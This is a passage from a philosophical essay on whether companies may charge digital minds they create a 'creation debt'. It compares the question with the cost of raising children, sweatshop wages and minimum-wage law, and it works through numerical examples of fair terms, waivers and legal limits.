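Whether the mind's agreement means anything depends on what would happen if it refused. If the company would switch it off, its agreement counts for no more than the drowning woman's promise to the passenger with the life preserver. The mind has a real choice only if it can keep running, work for other employers and buy computing time from other suppliers. Otherwise the company could accept its refusal and then raise the price of the mind's hardware by 19 a year.

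The mind would need information too, because it can't tell from its own experience whether the company spent 100 or 185 on creating it. It would also need time to learn what things cost and what other minds pay, so it couldn't judge a ten-year contract an hour after it was created.

If the mind had all this, it would have little reason to sign. It could keep 10 by accepting or 200 by refusing. Some minds might still accept because they were grateful or thought it fair, but a company could hardly count on that. If those that refused paid nothing, at least 53 out of every 100 would have to accept for the company to recover its costs in the cheap version, and 98 in the costly version. The company would probably create no minds, or would try hard to create minds that were sure to accept.

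Under a more practical arrangement, a mind that refused the harsh terms would still owe a moderate debt, say 12 a year. The company would make a profit in the cheap version whatever the mind decided, although in the costly version it would still need 93 out of 100 minds to accept the harsh terms. A mind might reasonably agree to pay more, such as 15 a year in return for faster hardware or training for a job it preferred. This would be an ordinary bargain, because the mind could turn it down and carry on with the life it had. But it never agreed to pay the 12, so the company would still have to justify that charge without appealing to consent.

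## Who should pay for creation, and what would fair terms be?

The obvious reason to charge a mind that never agreed to pay is that creating it cost money and the mind benefited. But children also cost money to raise and benefit from being raised, and parents don't bill them when they turn 18. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether parents or taxpayers should pay for children. Tomlin (2015), in *Should Kids Pay Their Own Way?*, pointed out that this leaves out the children themselves, who benefit most.

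### Parents, taxpayers and the cost of children

These philosophers usually assume that everyone starts with a fair share of resources, so that they can set aside the reasons for helping parents who are already poor. They then ask whether a couple who decide to have a child can expect their childless neighbours to help pay for it. Tomlin points out that if the couple had got a dog instead, they couldn't expect their neighbours to share the vet's bills.

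Eric Rakowski thinks the same applies to children. *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice* (Elford 2023) quotes a passage in which he observes that "babies are not brought by storks" and asks what right two people have to leave everyone else with less than a fair share. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams also think that, ideally, what a child receives should come out of the parents' share, but they allow that this may be different if other people benefit from the child's existence.

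Other people often do benefit from children, who grow up to become workers and taxpayers. Olsaretti, in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, gives the example of state pensions. If everyone draws the same pension whether or not they had children, everyone shares the benefits of children, and justice to parents may require everyone to share the costs too. But *Children as public goods at what cost* argues that if non-parents must contribute because they benefit, there is a limit to the total costs they can fairly be asked to share.

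Olsaretti also questions whether choosing to have a child makes someone responsible for all the costs. Elford reports her example of a motorcyclist who rides recklessly and gets hurt. We can agree the crash was the motorcyclist's fault without knowing whether she should pay for her treatment, and we certainly don't think passers-by may take her motorbike. To decide what she should bear, we need what Olsaretti calls a principle of stakes, which specifies the costs and benefits that should follow from a choice.

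The argument for making the chooser pay is stronger when the chooser is a company that creates minds for profit. Its customers benefit from the minds' work, but they already pay for it, and the mind's 200 comes from their payments. Taxpayers who have gained nothing else from the mind can reasonably refuse to contribute. If the government taxed the mind's earnings to fund pensions, the company would have some claim to public help by Olsaretti's reasoning.

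Rakowski's argument also counts against charging the mind. He objects to making people worse off because of someone else's decision, and the mind had even less say in its creation than the neighbours had in the couple's decision to have a child. The company can answer that the mind got a life, whereas the neighbours got nothing they wanted. The company's claim to repayment therefore depends on whether receiving a benefit can put someone in debt.

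### Tomlin's argument for billing the child

Tomlin argues that it sometimes can. He starts from the principle of fair play, which says that people who gain from others' costly efforts should do their share. This principle needs restricting, or it would let the uninvited window cleaner send you a bill. Tomlin thinks that someone can owe money for a benefit they never accepted if three conditions hold:

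- they needed it for an acceptable life;
- they were unable to consent when they received it;
- it was impossible or unreasonable to wait until they could.

He illustrates this with people trapped unconscious in machines, as in the film *The Matrix*. Rescuing them is expensive, and they can't agree to anything until they wake up. It seems reasonable to ask them afterwards to help cover the cost. But if a passing hairdresser trims their hair while they are unconscious, she can't charge them for it, because a haircut isn't essential and could have waited.

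Children need food, care and schooling before they are old enough to agree to pay for them, so Tomlin concludes that they could owe something when they grow up. They could owe it even though they were entitled to these things, just as the state must provide national defence but can still tax us to pay for it. Tomlin doesn't think children should bear the whole cost, because parents also benefit from raising them.

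He also says that those who provide such benefits can't expect to profit, or to charge for more than the benefit they gave. Under this rule, the company could charge no more than it spent, which is the same limit Wertheimer's competitive market would set.

But Tomlin is discussing the cost of raising a child who already exists, and a digital mind might need very little raising. Suppose the company in the cheap version spends 60 on building the program before it runs and 40 on teaching the mind afterwards. His conditions could cover only the 40, because the mind did not yet exist to need anything when the company spent the 60. Even the 40 would count only if the mind needed the teaching for an acceptable life and could not yet decide whether to pay for it. If it started with an adult's understanding, the company could ask whether it wanted the teaching.

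### The helicopter pilot's invoice

Unlike people who rescue strangers from machines, parents also cause their children's needs. Tomlin considers this problem with two cases. In one, Bart knocks Lisa unconscious, and he should obviously pay for the expensive medical care she needs. In the other, he saves her from drowning at such great risk to himself that he had no duty to try. She again needs expensive care, which she wouldn't have needed if he had let her drown, but that doesn't mean he should pay for it. Tomlin thinks his argument works as long as creating children doesn't harm them in a way that calls for compensation.

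Magnusson (2018), in *Parental Justice and the Kids Pay View*, replies that neither case is much like having a child. Lisa would have died if Bart had done nothing, whereas nobody suffers if a couple remain childless. He offers the case of Alan, a retired helicopter pilot who longs to be a hero and sets off an avalanche that traps some hikers. Alan flies them to safety and hands each of them an invoice. The rescue meets all three of Tomlin's conditions, at least once the avalanche has fallen, but the hikers owe Alan nothing, because he could have avoided the cost of a rescue by not trapping them.

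Magnusson changes the story to address the objection that Alan harmed the hikers, while parents don't harm their children. In the new version, the experience leaves the hikers better off by bringing them closer together and deepening their appreciation of life, and Alan could foresee this. They may have reason to be grateful, but it still seems wrong to charge them for the helicopter. Magnusson thinks parents likewise can't charge their children for meeting needs the parents created, especially when they did so because they wanted to raise a child.

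The company resembles Alan more than parents do in one respect, because it created the mind to make money. But even in the happier version of the story, Alan puts people who were safe in danger without their permission, which may explain much of our reaction to his invoice. The company didn't take the mind out of safety, since the mind didn't exist before the company created it.

Magnusson's argument is most convincing against charging the mind for things it needs only because the company made it, such as hardware and basic training. The company could reply that it wants a share of the mind's earnings, which go well beyond those needs. It would then be charging for a benefit that nobody needed before the mind existed, and Tomlin's argument doesn't cover such benefits. Magnusson compares the happier hikers to people in a Robert Nozick example who have books thrown through their windows by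 someone who then wants to be paid. If he is right, the company isn't entitled to charge the mind anything.

### Could the company owe the mind?

Shiffrin's view is even less favourable to the company, because she thinks we can harm people by creating them even if their lives are worth living. If creators must compensate those they harm, the company may owe money to the mind. Magnusson suggests a case that makes this easier to accept. Bart knocks Lisa unconscious to perform an operation he is keen to try, and it makes her more intelligent. Few people would expect her to pay for it, and she could even demand compensation for what he did while being glad of the result.

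Tomlin notes that if parents owe their child less in compensation than it cost to raise her, she might still have to contribute to the difference. Suppose the company owes the mind 25 for burdens that came with being created. The most it could then recover would be 75 in the cheap version and 160 in the costly one, so it would lose 25 either way.

It is hard to know where a figure like 25 would come from. If all creation is harmful, parents owe compensation even to happy children, which many people will find hard to believe. The harm caused by the debt itself is easier to assess, and the simplest way to compensate the mind for it is to reduce the debt.

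### Four ways to set the debt

If Magnusson is wrong and the company may charge something, we can compare four rules. The company might charge nothing, charge only what it spent, split the joint gain equally with the mind, or take as much as it can while leaving the mind enough to live decently. The joint gain, meaning the surplus after the cost of creation, is 100 in the cheap version and 15 in the costly one. We again assume that a decent life requires 3 a year, or 30 over the mind's life.

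| Rule | Creation costs 100 | Creation costs 185 |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | Mind pays 0 and keeps 200; company loses 100 | Mind pays 0 and keeps 200; company loses 185 |
| Cost only | Mind pays 100 and keeps 100; company breaks even | Mind pays 185 and keeps 15; company breaks even |
| Equal division | Mind pays 150 and keeps 50; company gains 50 | Mind pays 192.50 and keeps 7.50; company gains 7.50 |
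| Decent minimum | Mind pays 170 and keeps 30; company gains 70 | Mind pays 170 and keeps 30; company loses 15 |

In the cheap version, every rule leaves the mind at least 30, and the company loses money only if it charges nothing. None of the rules would allow the company to take the 190 it gets under the harsh terms. Under the milder terms it takes 120, which is more than its cost but less than it would get if the gain were divided equally.

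In the costly version, no rule can both let the company break even and leave the mind enough to live on, because the mind needs 30 and there is only 15 to divide. An equal division takes more from the mind than the harsh terms do. A company that took 190 could truthfully say that it had given the mind two thirds of the gain, but that would be only 10 of the 30 the mind needs.

If creation costs more than 170, somebody has to make up the difference or the company should not create the mind. The company might accept a loss of 15 for other reasons, such as what it would learn from the project. The public might also pay, if it expected to benefit enough from the mind's existence.

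The rules also create different incentives. Suppose the company's carelessness raises the cost from 100 to 120. If it charges only the cost, the mind's debt rises by the full 20, so the company has no reason to be careful. Under equal division, the debt rises by 10. Under the decent minimum, it doesn't rise at all. A better version of the cost-only rule would charge what a competent creator would have spent.

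Equal division has a different problem, because it ignores the effort the mind puts into its work. Suppose the mind would want 4 a year, or 40 over ten years, to make up for that effort. In the cheap version, this reduces the joint gain to 60. Equal division would then give the company 30 on top of its costs, so the mind would owe 130 instead of 150. In the costly version, compensation for effort and the cost of creation add up to 225, more than the mind earns. The project would then be worthwhile only if the mind's life had enough value apart from money.

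### Interest

The company case leaves out interest, which makes the company look greedier than it might be. If the company spends 100 at the start and gets back 10 a year for ten years, it has recovered its money but earned nothing for going without it. To earn 5% a year, it would have to collect about 13 a year, slightly more than under the milder terms. In the costly version, it would have to collect about 24 a year, more than the 20 the mind earns.

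The harsh terms in the cheap version give the company a return of almost 14% a year. This would be a very good return on a safe loan, but investors in a risky business might well expect more. The company could therefore argue that its profit of 90 is a reward for taking a risk. Whether this is a good argument depends on what the risk was and who bore it.

### Should successful minds pay for failures?

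Suppose each attempt to create a mind costs 100 and only 53 in 100 attempts succeed. The company then has to recover about 189 from each successful mind to break even. The harsh terms now bring in almost no profit, although the mind pays the same 190 as before.

Drug companies similarly argue that the price of a successful drug has to cover the cost of the many that failed, because otherwise nobody would pay to test new ones. Engineers at a company that makes digital minds may also have learned from their failures how to build the minds that worked.

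Some failures produce no mind at all, but others produce a mind that can't support itself. Suppose the company creates ten minds for 100 each. Eight earn the usual 200, but the other two, through no fault of their own, earn only their running costs. They can't repay anything, and each needs another 30 to live decently. If the eight successful minds share all the costs, including this support, each pays 132.50 and keeps 67.50.

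Tomlin gives a reason to spread costs this way. He worries that his view would leave people who were sick as children with larger debts than people who were healthy. He replies that if society initially pays for children's needs, all children benefit from one scheme and can share its costs fairly. His example is a town that has to treat its water to prevent a deadly disease. One additive would protect everyone at a cost of 10 each. The town could instead use two additives, one that protects half its people for 5 each and another that protects the other half for 15 each. He thinks the town has strong moral reasons to choose the single additive, because nobody should pay three times as much for having different genes.

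The ten minds could share their costs for the same reason, since any of them might have been one of the unlucky two. But this doesn't settle how much the company should contribute. The company has a stronger duty to support those two than the other eight minds do, because it chose to create all ten knowing that some might struggle. *The Value in Procreation* (Meijers 2020) discusses a couple who have a child they can't afford, and the company is in the same position if it runs out of money. Either the child goes without or other people have to pay, and those who think parents should bear the costs say the couple have treated those other people unjustly.

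When an attempt produces no mind, only the investors lose anything. They usually accept such losses because they keep the profits from successful attempts. If the company bills the minds it creates for its failed attempts and still keeps the profits, it shifts its risk onto them without sharing the reward. Charging for failures is fairer if the minds also gain when fewer attempts fail than expected. For example, if 80 attempts in 100 succeed instead of the expected 53, the cost per mind falls from 189 to 125, and each mind that paid 189 should get 64 back.

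Even under a fair scheme, the decent minimum means the company can collect at most 170 from the mind. In the cheap version, at least 59 in 100 attempts must therefore succeed for the company to break even. In the costly version, it would lose money even if every attempt succeeded.

Copying creates another problem that human parents don't have. Suppose a program costs 100,000 to design and each copy costs another 10 to start. If the company makes 1,000 copies, each one's share of the cost is 110. If it makes 10,000, the share falls to 20. If it kept charging 110, it would collect 1.1 million for copies that cost 200,000 in total. To recover only its costs, it would have to reduce the debt as it made more copies and give refunds to the earlier ones.

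### A share of earnings

*Prudential reasons for designing entitled chatbots* describes a worry that robots with rights would probably never exist, because no company would develop a product it could never sell. *If robots are people, can they be made for profit?* (Chomanski, 2021) also discusses the commercial implications of treating robots as persons. But a company could be paid for creating a mind without selling it, by collecting a debt or receiving a share of what the mind earns.

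In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein expect critics to say that companies would have no reason to create AIs that owned their own labour. They answer that AI companies could still be compensated, "possibly by being granted a share of their creations' earnings", but they don't specify how large that share should be.

Salib and Goldstein's own argument gives a reason to keep the creator's share of an AI's earnings small. They think that AIs with goals of their own will work harder and innovate more if they can keep what they earn, and that those whose owners take everything will do as little as they can. They cite research finding that abolishing serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by between 39% and 86%. Human serfs may be a poor guide to how digital minds would behave, and a free mind that owes money isn't a serf. But if incentives matter as much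 as Salib and Goldstein believe, taking a very large share would sacrifice many of the benefits they hope for.

The harsh terms take 95% of what the mind is expected to earn. If the company charged this as a share, a mind that worked harder and earned an extra 10 would keep only 0.50 of it. With a fixed payment of 19 a year, it would keep all 10. But a fixed payment has the rigidity that worried Hanson. If the mind's income fell to 15, it would owe more than it had earned. A 95% share would leave it 0.75, which isn't enough to live on either, but the mind wouldn't fall further into debt.

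Better terms could protect the mind's basic needs and end once it had repaid the cost. In the cheap version, for example, the company could take 60% of whatever the mind earned above 3 a year until it had collected 100. A mind earning 20 would pay 10.20 a year and finish in the tenth year. If it earned 30 instead, it would finish in the seventh. In a year when it earned only 5, it would pay 1.20. Some minds would never repay the full amount, so the company would have to absorb the loss or charge the others slightly more.

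The limit on the total is especially important for minds that could run for a very long time. Without it, even a 10% share, far less than a debt that takes 95%, could add up to more than the cost of creation. A mind that cost 100 to create and earned 20 a year would pay 400 over 200 years, and it would still owe a tenth of whatever it earned next.

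## Should harsh creation debts be forbidden?

A company that can collect 190 from a mind is unlikely to settle for 100 just to be fairer. Somebody would probably have to make it, perhaps by passing a law, refusing to enforce its contracts or persuading its customers to go elsewhere. But even if the harsh terms are wrong, it doesn't follow that anyone should do these things. It can be wrong to break a promise to visit a lonely friend, but hardly anyone wants the police to enforce such promises. And many people who oppose a ban on sweatshops do so out of concern for the workers, whatever they think of the employers.

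### Faraci's Reasonable View

Faraci describes a position that both sides of the sweatshop debate have tended to overlook. He imagines a business owner who offers a man a full-time job at a wage too low to meet his basic needs. She could pay him more and still make a profit. He has no better option, and wouldn't have one if her business didn't exist, so he accepts. The deal harms nobody else. Outsiders can't get her to raise the wage, and if they interfere, she will withdraw the offer. Faraci thinks we can reasonably say both that she acts wrongly and that outsiders should leave the deal alone. He calls this the Reasonable View.

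Faraci argues that a job offer can be wrong even if nobody should stop it, because the owner and outsiders have different options. The owner can hire the man fairly, hire him unfairly or not hire him. Outsiders may not force her to hire someone she is entitled to turn away, so they can only leave him with a bad job or with none. Similarly, if a boat owner demands $10,000 to rescue a drowning man and nobody else can save him or bring the price down, bystanders should let the rescue go ahead, but that doesn't make the price acceptable. Faraci suspects that the nonworseness claim seems plausible partly because people confuse what the person making an offer may do with what everyone else should allow.

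A company could appeal to the Reasonable View, admitting that its harsh terms wrong the mind but arguing that a law against them would only take away the mind's one chance to exist.

### Who loses from a ban

Suppose a government bans sweatshops and Qaifa's factory closes. She goes back to farming, and she can complain to the politicians that the ban made her worse off. Suppose instead that the government limits the debt of any mind created from next year onwards to 12 a year. In the cheap version, the company still makes a profit on these milder terms, so it creates the mind, which keeps 80 instead of 10. In the costly version, the company would make a loss, so it creates nothing. No mind goes back to a worse life, and none can complain that the limit prevented it from existing.

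The main reason for tolerating the unfair job therefore doesn't apply in the costly version. Outsiders tolerate the job for the sake of the man who would lose it, and the costly version has nobody in his position. The limit also doesn't force the company to do anything it is entitled to refuse, because the company may still choose to create no mind.

Some existing people would lose from the limit. The company's profit would fall by 70 in the cheap version and 5 in the costly one, its customers might have to do without the mind's work, and some of its engineers might lose their jobs. These losses matter, but the company can't present them as losses to the mind.

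The comparison is less simple if the limit also applies to minds that are already running. Each would gain 7 a year, provided that the company kept it running. The company would have a financial reason to do so while it could still collect 12 a year. If the law cancelled the debts entirely, the company might switch the minds off and use the hardware for something else, and the law would have to prevent that. Lenders who had relied on receiving 18.50 a year would lose money too.

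It would be easier to set the limit before companies had created many minds. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that societies may soon have to decide whether to restrict which digital minds anyone may create, and whether such minds should have rights to wages and property. They think early decisions could have lasting effects on digital minds' welfare. They also warn that giving AIs more freedom could make it easier for them to take power from humans. A limit on debt carries some of that risk because it would leave minds with more money, but it gives them much less than full political rights would.

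### Lives that nobody creates

Treating existence as a benefit need not change the comparison with sweatshops because, as Parfit accepts, nobody goes without that benefit if the company creates no mind. We can count the costly mind's absence as a loss only if we think more worthwhile lives make the world better, even though nobody suffers when those lives are missing. Total utilitarians think this because they judge outcomes by adding up everyone's wellbeing.

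Faraci sketches a theory that puts welfare before fairness when the two conflict. Outsiders who want to stop a sweatshop face such a conflict, so on this theory they should tolerate the unfair wage. In the costly version, a government faces the same conflict if a life never lived counts as lost welfare. If it doesn't, the only welfare at stake is that of existing people, such as the investors who would miss a profit of 5, and the case for tolerating the harsh terms is much weaker.

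Suppose companies could create 100 minds, of which 60 would be cheap to create and 40 costly. Without the limit, they create all 100, which keep a total of 1,000 units of money. With the limit, they create only the 60 cheap ones, which keep 4,800. If everything else in a mind's life is worth as much to it as 95 units of money, the minds' total wellbeing is the same either way. If it is worth more, the total is higher without the limit. This calculation leaves out the companies' profits, which the limit reduces by 4,400. A total utilitarian who included them would support the limit only if money did more good for the minds than for the investors.

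A total utilitarian might therefore oppose the limit, but the same reasoning supports much harsher terms. The company could take 199 from each mind and spend the money on creating others, as long as all their lives were worth living. Rendall objects to total utilitarianism because it leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are very good. Human parents are unlikely to face this choice, but a company that can copy software might.

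Rendall prefers to look at the proportion of people who have enough for a decent life. For new people, he considers either maximizing the proportion who have enough or counting only those who could have had enough. If a mind again needs 30 over its life, the costly mind can't have enough without a subsidy, so the first rule counts against creating it, while the second allows it. Rendall doesn't firmly choose between them, but both count against leaving the cheap mind with 10 when it could easily have 30.

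Someone who regrets the loss of the costly minds could also support a better limit. If the law let the company collect 5 more than it spent on creation, it could take 105 from the cheap mind, which would keep 95. It could still take 190 from the costly mind, so it would have as much reason as before to create that mind. Officials would have to check what each mind had cost, and the costly mind would still be poor. But this limit would still let the company create both kinds of mind, and it would stop the company from taking most of what it doesn't need.

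### Rights that nobody can waive

The company might accept such a limit but argue that minds should be free to waive it. Rendall would reject this, as he rejects letting tenants sign away their right to a habitable home, because each waiver helps one person but leaves the group with less than its share.

Suppose that in the cheap version the company will create one mind, and possible minds could bid for the place. If the debt is 120, one of them could improve its chances by offering 130. Another would then offer 140, and the bidding would continue until the winner had promised almost everything it would earn. Each bidder has a good reason to raise its offer, because otherwise the company will choose another. But the company would have created one mind anyway, so the bidding only leaves that mind with almost nothing instead of 80.

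Rendall compares this to a minimum wage, which protects workers as a group even though it may shut out less capable workers who could find jobs only by accepting less. He quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin, who observes that a right nobody can waive seems odd if it is meant to benefit its holder, because we invoke it to stop her from doing what she wants. Hardin thinks such rights make sense only as protection for a group whose members would otherwise undercut one another.

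The minds that lose the bidding never exist, but Rendall uses the ticket touts to argue that a group can get less than its share even if we ignore those who miss out. But the touts' buyers do worse as a group only because the same number of people would have seen the game anyway. This matches the cheap version, in which the company creates one mind whether or not it can waive the limit. In the costly version, the company creates no mind under a limit of 12 a year, so refusing the waiver doesn't get minds a better deal, much as forbidding a landlord to let a shabby flat he can't afford to repair doesn't get tenants a better flat.

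The argument works better for minds that already exist, because they can undercut one another. Suppose a company controls 900 jobs and has 1,000 minds that each owe it 12 a year. If the minds can waive the limit, the company can give the jobs to those that agree to pay 13. The 100 left without work will then offer to pay 14, and the others will have to match them. A mind that refuses will lose its job, but they would all be better off if none could agree to pay more. Forbidding these waivers wouldn't prevent any mind from existing.

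### Campaigns against sweatshops in Indonesia

The Reasonable View assumes that outsiders can only end the deal. Faraci makes this assumption for the sake of argument and notes that some critics think outside pressure can improve sweatshops without reducing employment. Harrison and Scorse (2004) tested this in *Moving Up or Moving Out?* with data from Indonesia, where factories came under two kinds of pressure in the 1990s. The United States threatened to withdraw Indonesia's tariff privileges because of concerns about workers' rights, and the Indonesian government responded by raising the minimum wage, which doubled in real terms. At the same time, campaigners publicised conditions in factories that supplied companies such as Nike.

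The minimum wage applied to all manufacturers, but the campaigners concentrated on textiles, clothing and footwear, so Harrison and Scorse could try to separate the effects of the wage law and the campaign. They used the government's annual survey of factories with more than 20 workers to compare wage changes between 1990 and 1996, focusing on foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted industries.

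They estimated that the higher minimum wage raised unskilled workers' real wages by about 25%. In the targeted plants, wages rose by a further 10 to 20% compared with other foreign-owned or exporting plants. Skilled workers didn't get the same extra rise, which makes it less likely that the targeted industries were simply booming. The plants don't seem to have offset the cost by cutting other benefits.

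The minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points, but the campaigns didn't reduce it. Targeted plants were more likely to close, but those that stayed open hired enough people to make up for the lost jobs. In a later version of the study, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), Harrison and Scorse found that the campaigns had reduced profits and investment and made smaller plants more likely to close. They again found no significant effect on employment.

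This evidence is encouraging but limited. Harrison and Scorse inferred the campaigns' effect from each plant's industry, ownership and exports, so anything else that raised unskilled wages in the same plants could be mistaken for that effect. The campaigns may also have come at a favourable time. Harrison and Scorse explain in *Improving the conditions of workers?* (2005) that demand for clothes and shoes was growing, which helped foreign and exporting firms to employ more people despite the higher wages.

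Factories in Bangladesh seem to have fared worse. After the Rana Plaza factory disaster in 2013, pressure from campaigners led to two major agreements on fire and building safety, which clothing brands enforced. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, a study featured by the free-market Mercatus Center, compared Bangladesh with a combination of other countries chosen to resemble it. It estimated that the response to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017. We would have to weigh these losses against any deaths and injuries the agreements prevented.

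Indonesian plants that could afford higher wages resemble the company in the cheap version, while the small plants that closed are closer to the company in the costly version. But people lose their jobs when a factory closes, whereas a project to create a mind can be cancelled without making any mind worse off. A limit on debt could therefore be justified even if it stopped more deals than the Indonesian campaigns did.

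Two other findings are more worrying for supporters of a limit. Harrison and Scorse think the campaigns probably led some plants to leave Indonesia, and a company could move software abroad much more easily than a shoe factory. A national limit might change where minds run without changing what they owe. Many Indonesian firms also ignored the minimum wage. By 1999, only about half of plants paid their production workers an average wage above the legal minimum, and the fine in the mid-1990s was $50. In 1995, 70% of foreign firms complied, compared with less than 40% of domestic ones, perhaps because foreign firms had more to fear from bad publicity. A company that sells minds' work to well-known brands might respond to the same pressure.

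### Chomanski's case against criminal penalties

Chomanski (2023) argues in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* that governments generally shouldn't make it a crime to build minds whose strongest desire is to serve us. He accepts that building them may well be immoral, as he argued in his earlier article on manipulativeness. But criminal punishment involves force, so he asks whether a private person could justifiably use similar force against someone who had done a similar wrong.

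Chomanski argues by analogy that we shouldn't imprison people for building willing servants. In one example, a professor who wants an intellectual heir persuades a trusting student to pursue an academic career in philosophy and deliberately doesn't mention other careers that would suit her equally well. Kidnapping him and locking him in a closet in response would be going much too far. In another, a couple conceive a son only so that he can work on their farm, and they bring him up to be obedient, though they would grudgingly let him leave. It would be just as excessive for a neighbour to lock the couple in her barn for a year. Chomanski allows a possible exception for extreme servility, such as a mind that would gladly die to spare its owner a minor discomfort. In other cases, he suggests responses such as withdrawing public funds, refusing to do business with the people responsible and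 arguing against what they do.

Chomanski writes about creating servants and doesn't discuss debt. One of his reasons is the non-identity problem, which makes it unclear whether creating a mind with servile desires harms it. This reason is less persuasive for harsh terms, because the company could have run the same mind on milder ones. He also argues that prison would be excessive even if the servants were harmed. That could be a good reason not to imprison the company's directors, but there are other ways to limit a debt.

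Suppose the farmers' son leaves home at 18, and his parents send him a bill for 95% of his wages for the next ten years. When he refuses to pay, they ask a court to seize the money. The state would use force only if the judge agreed to collect the debt. Chomanski's reluctance to use force is therefore a reason for courts to refuse to enforce harsh creation debts, unless the company can show that it is entitled to the money.

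Force is harder to avoid if the company can collect without a court, for example by controlling the mind's bank account and deducting 19 a year automatically. A court could order the company to repay the excess, but if the company ignored the order, the state would eventually have to force it to pay. Chomanski raises a similar problem when he considers merely banning the professor from advising students. If the professor ignored the ban, enforcing it could still end with him in jail. But most people think a court may force an employer to hand over wages it has wrongly kept. The professor and the farmers don't take anyone's earnings, so these examples don't show whether the company should have to return the mind's earnings.

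Chomanski also doubts that any law could draw a precise line between acceptable and extreme servility, and suggests letting different communities draw it in different places. A limit on debt is easier to define, because courts can examine what a company spent and what it collected. But if limits varied widely, companies could create minds where the limits were weakest. A country could reduce this problem by refusing to enforce excessive debts, regardless of where the mind was created, and by letting the mind sue to recover what it had overpaid. The mind would also need protection from being switched off before its case reached court.
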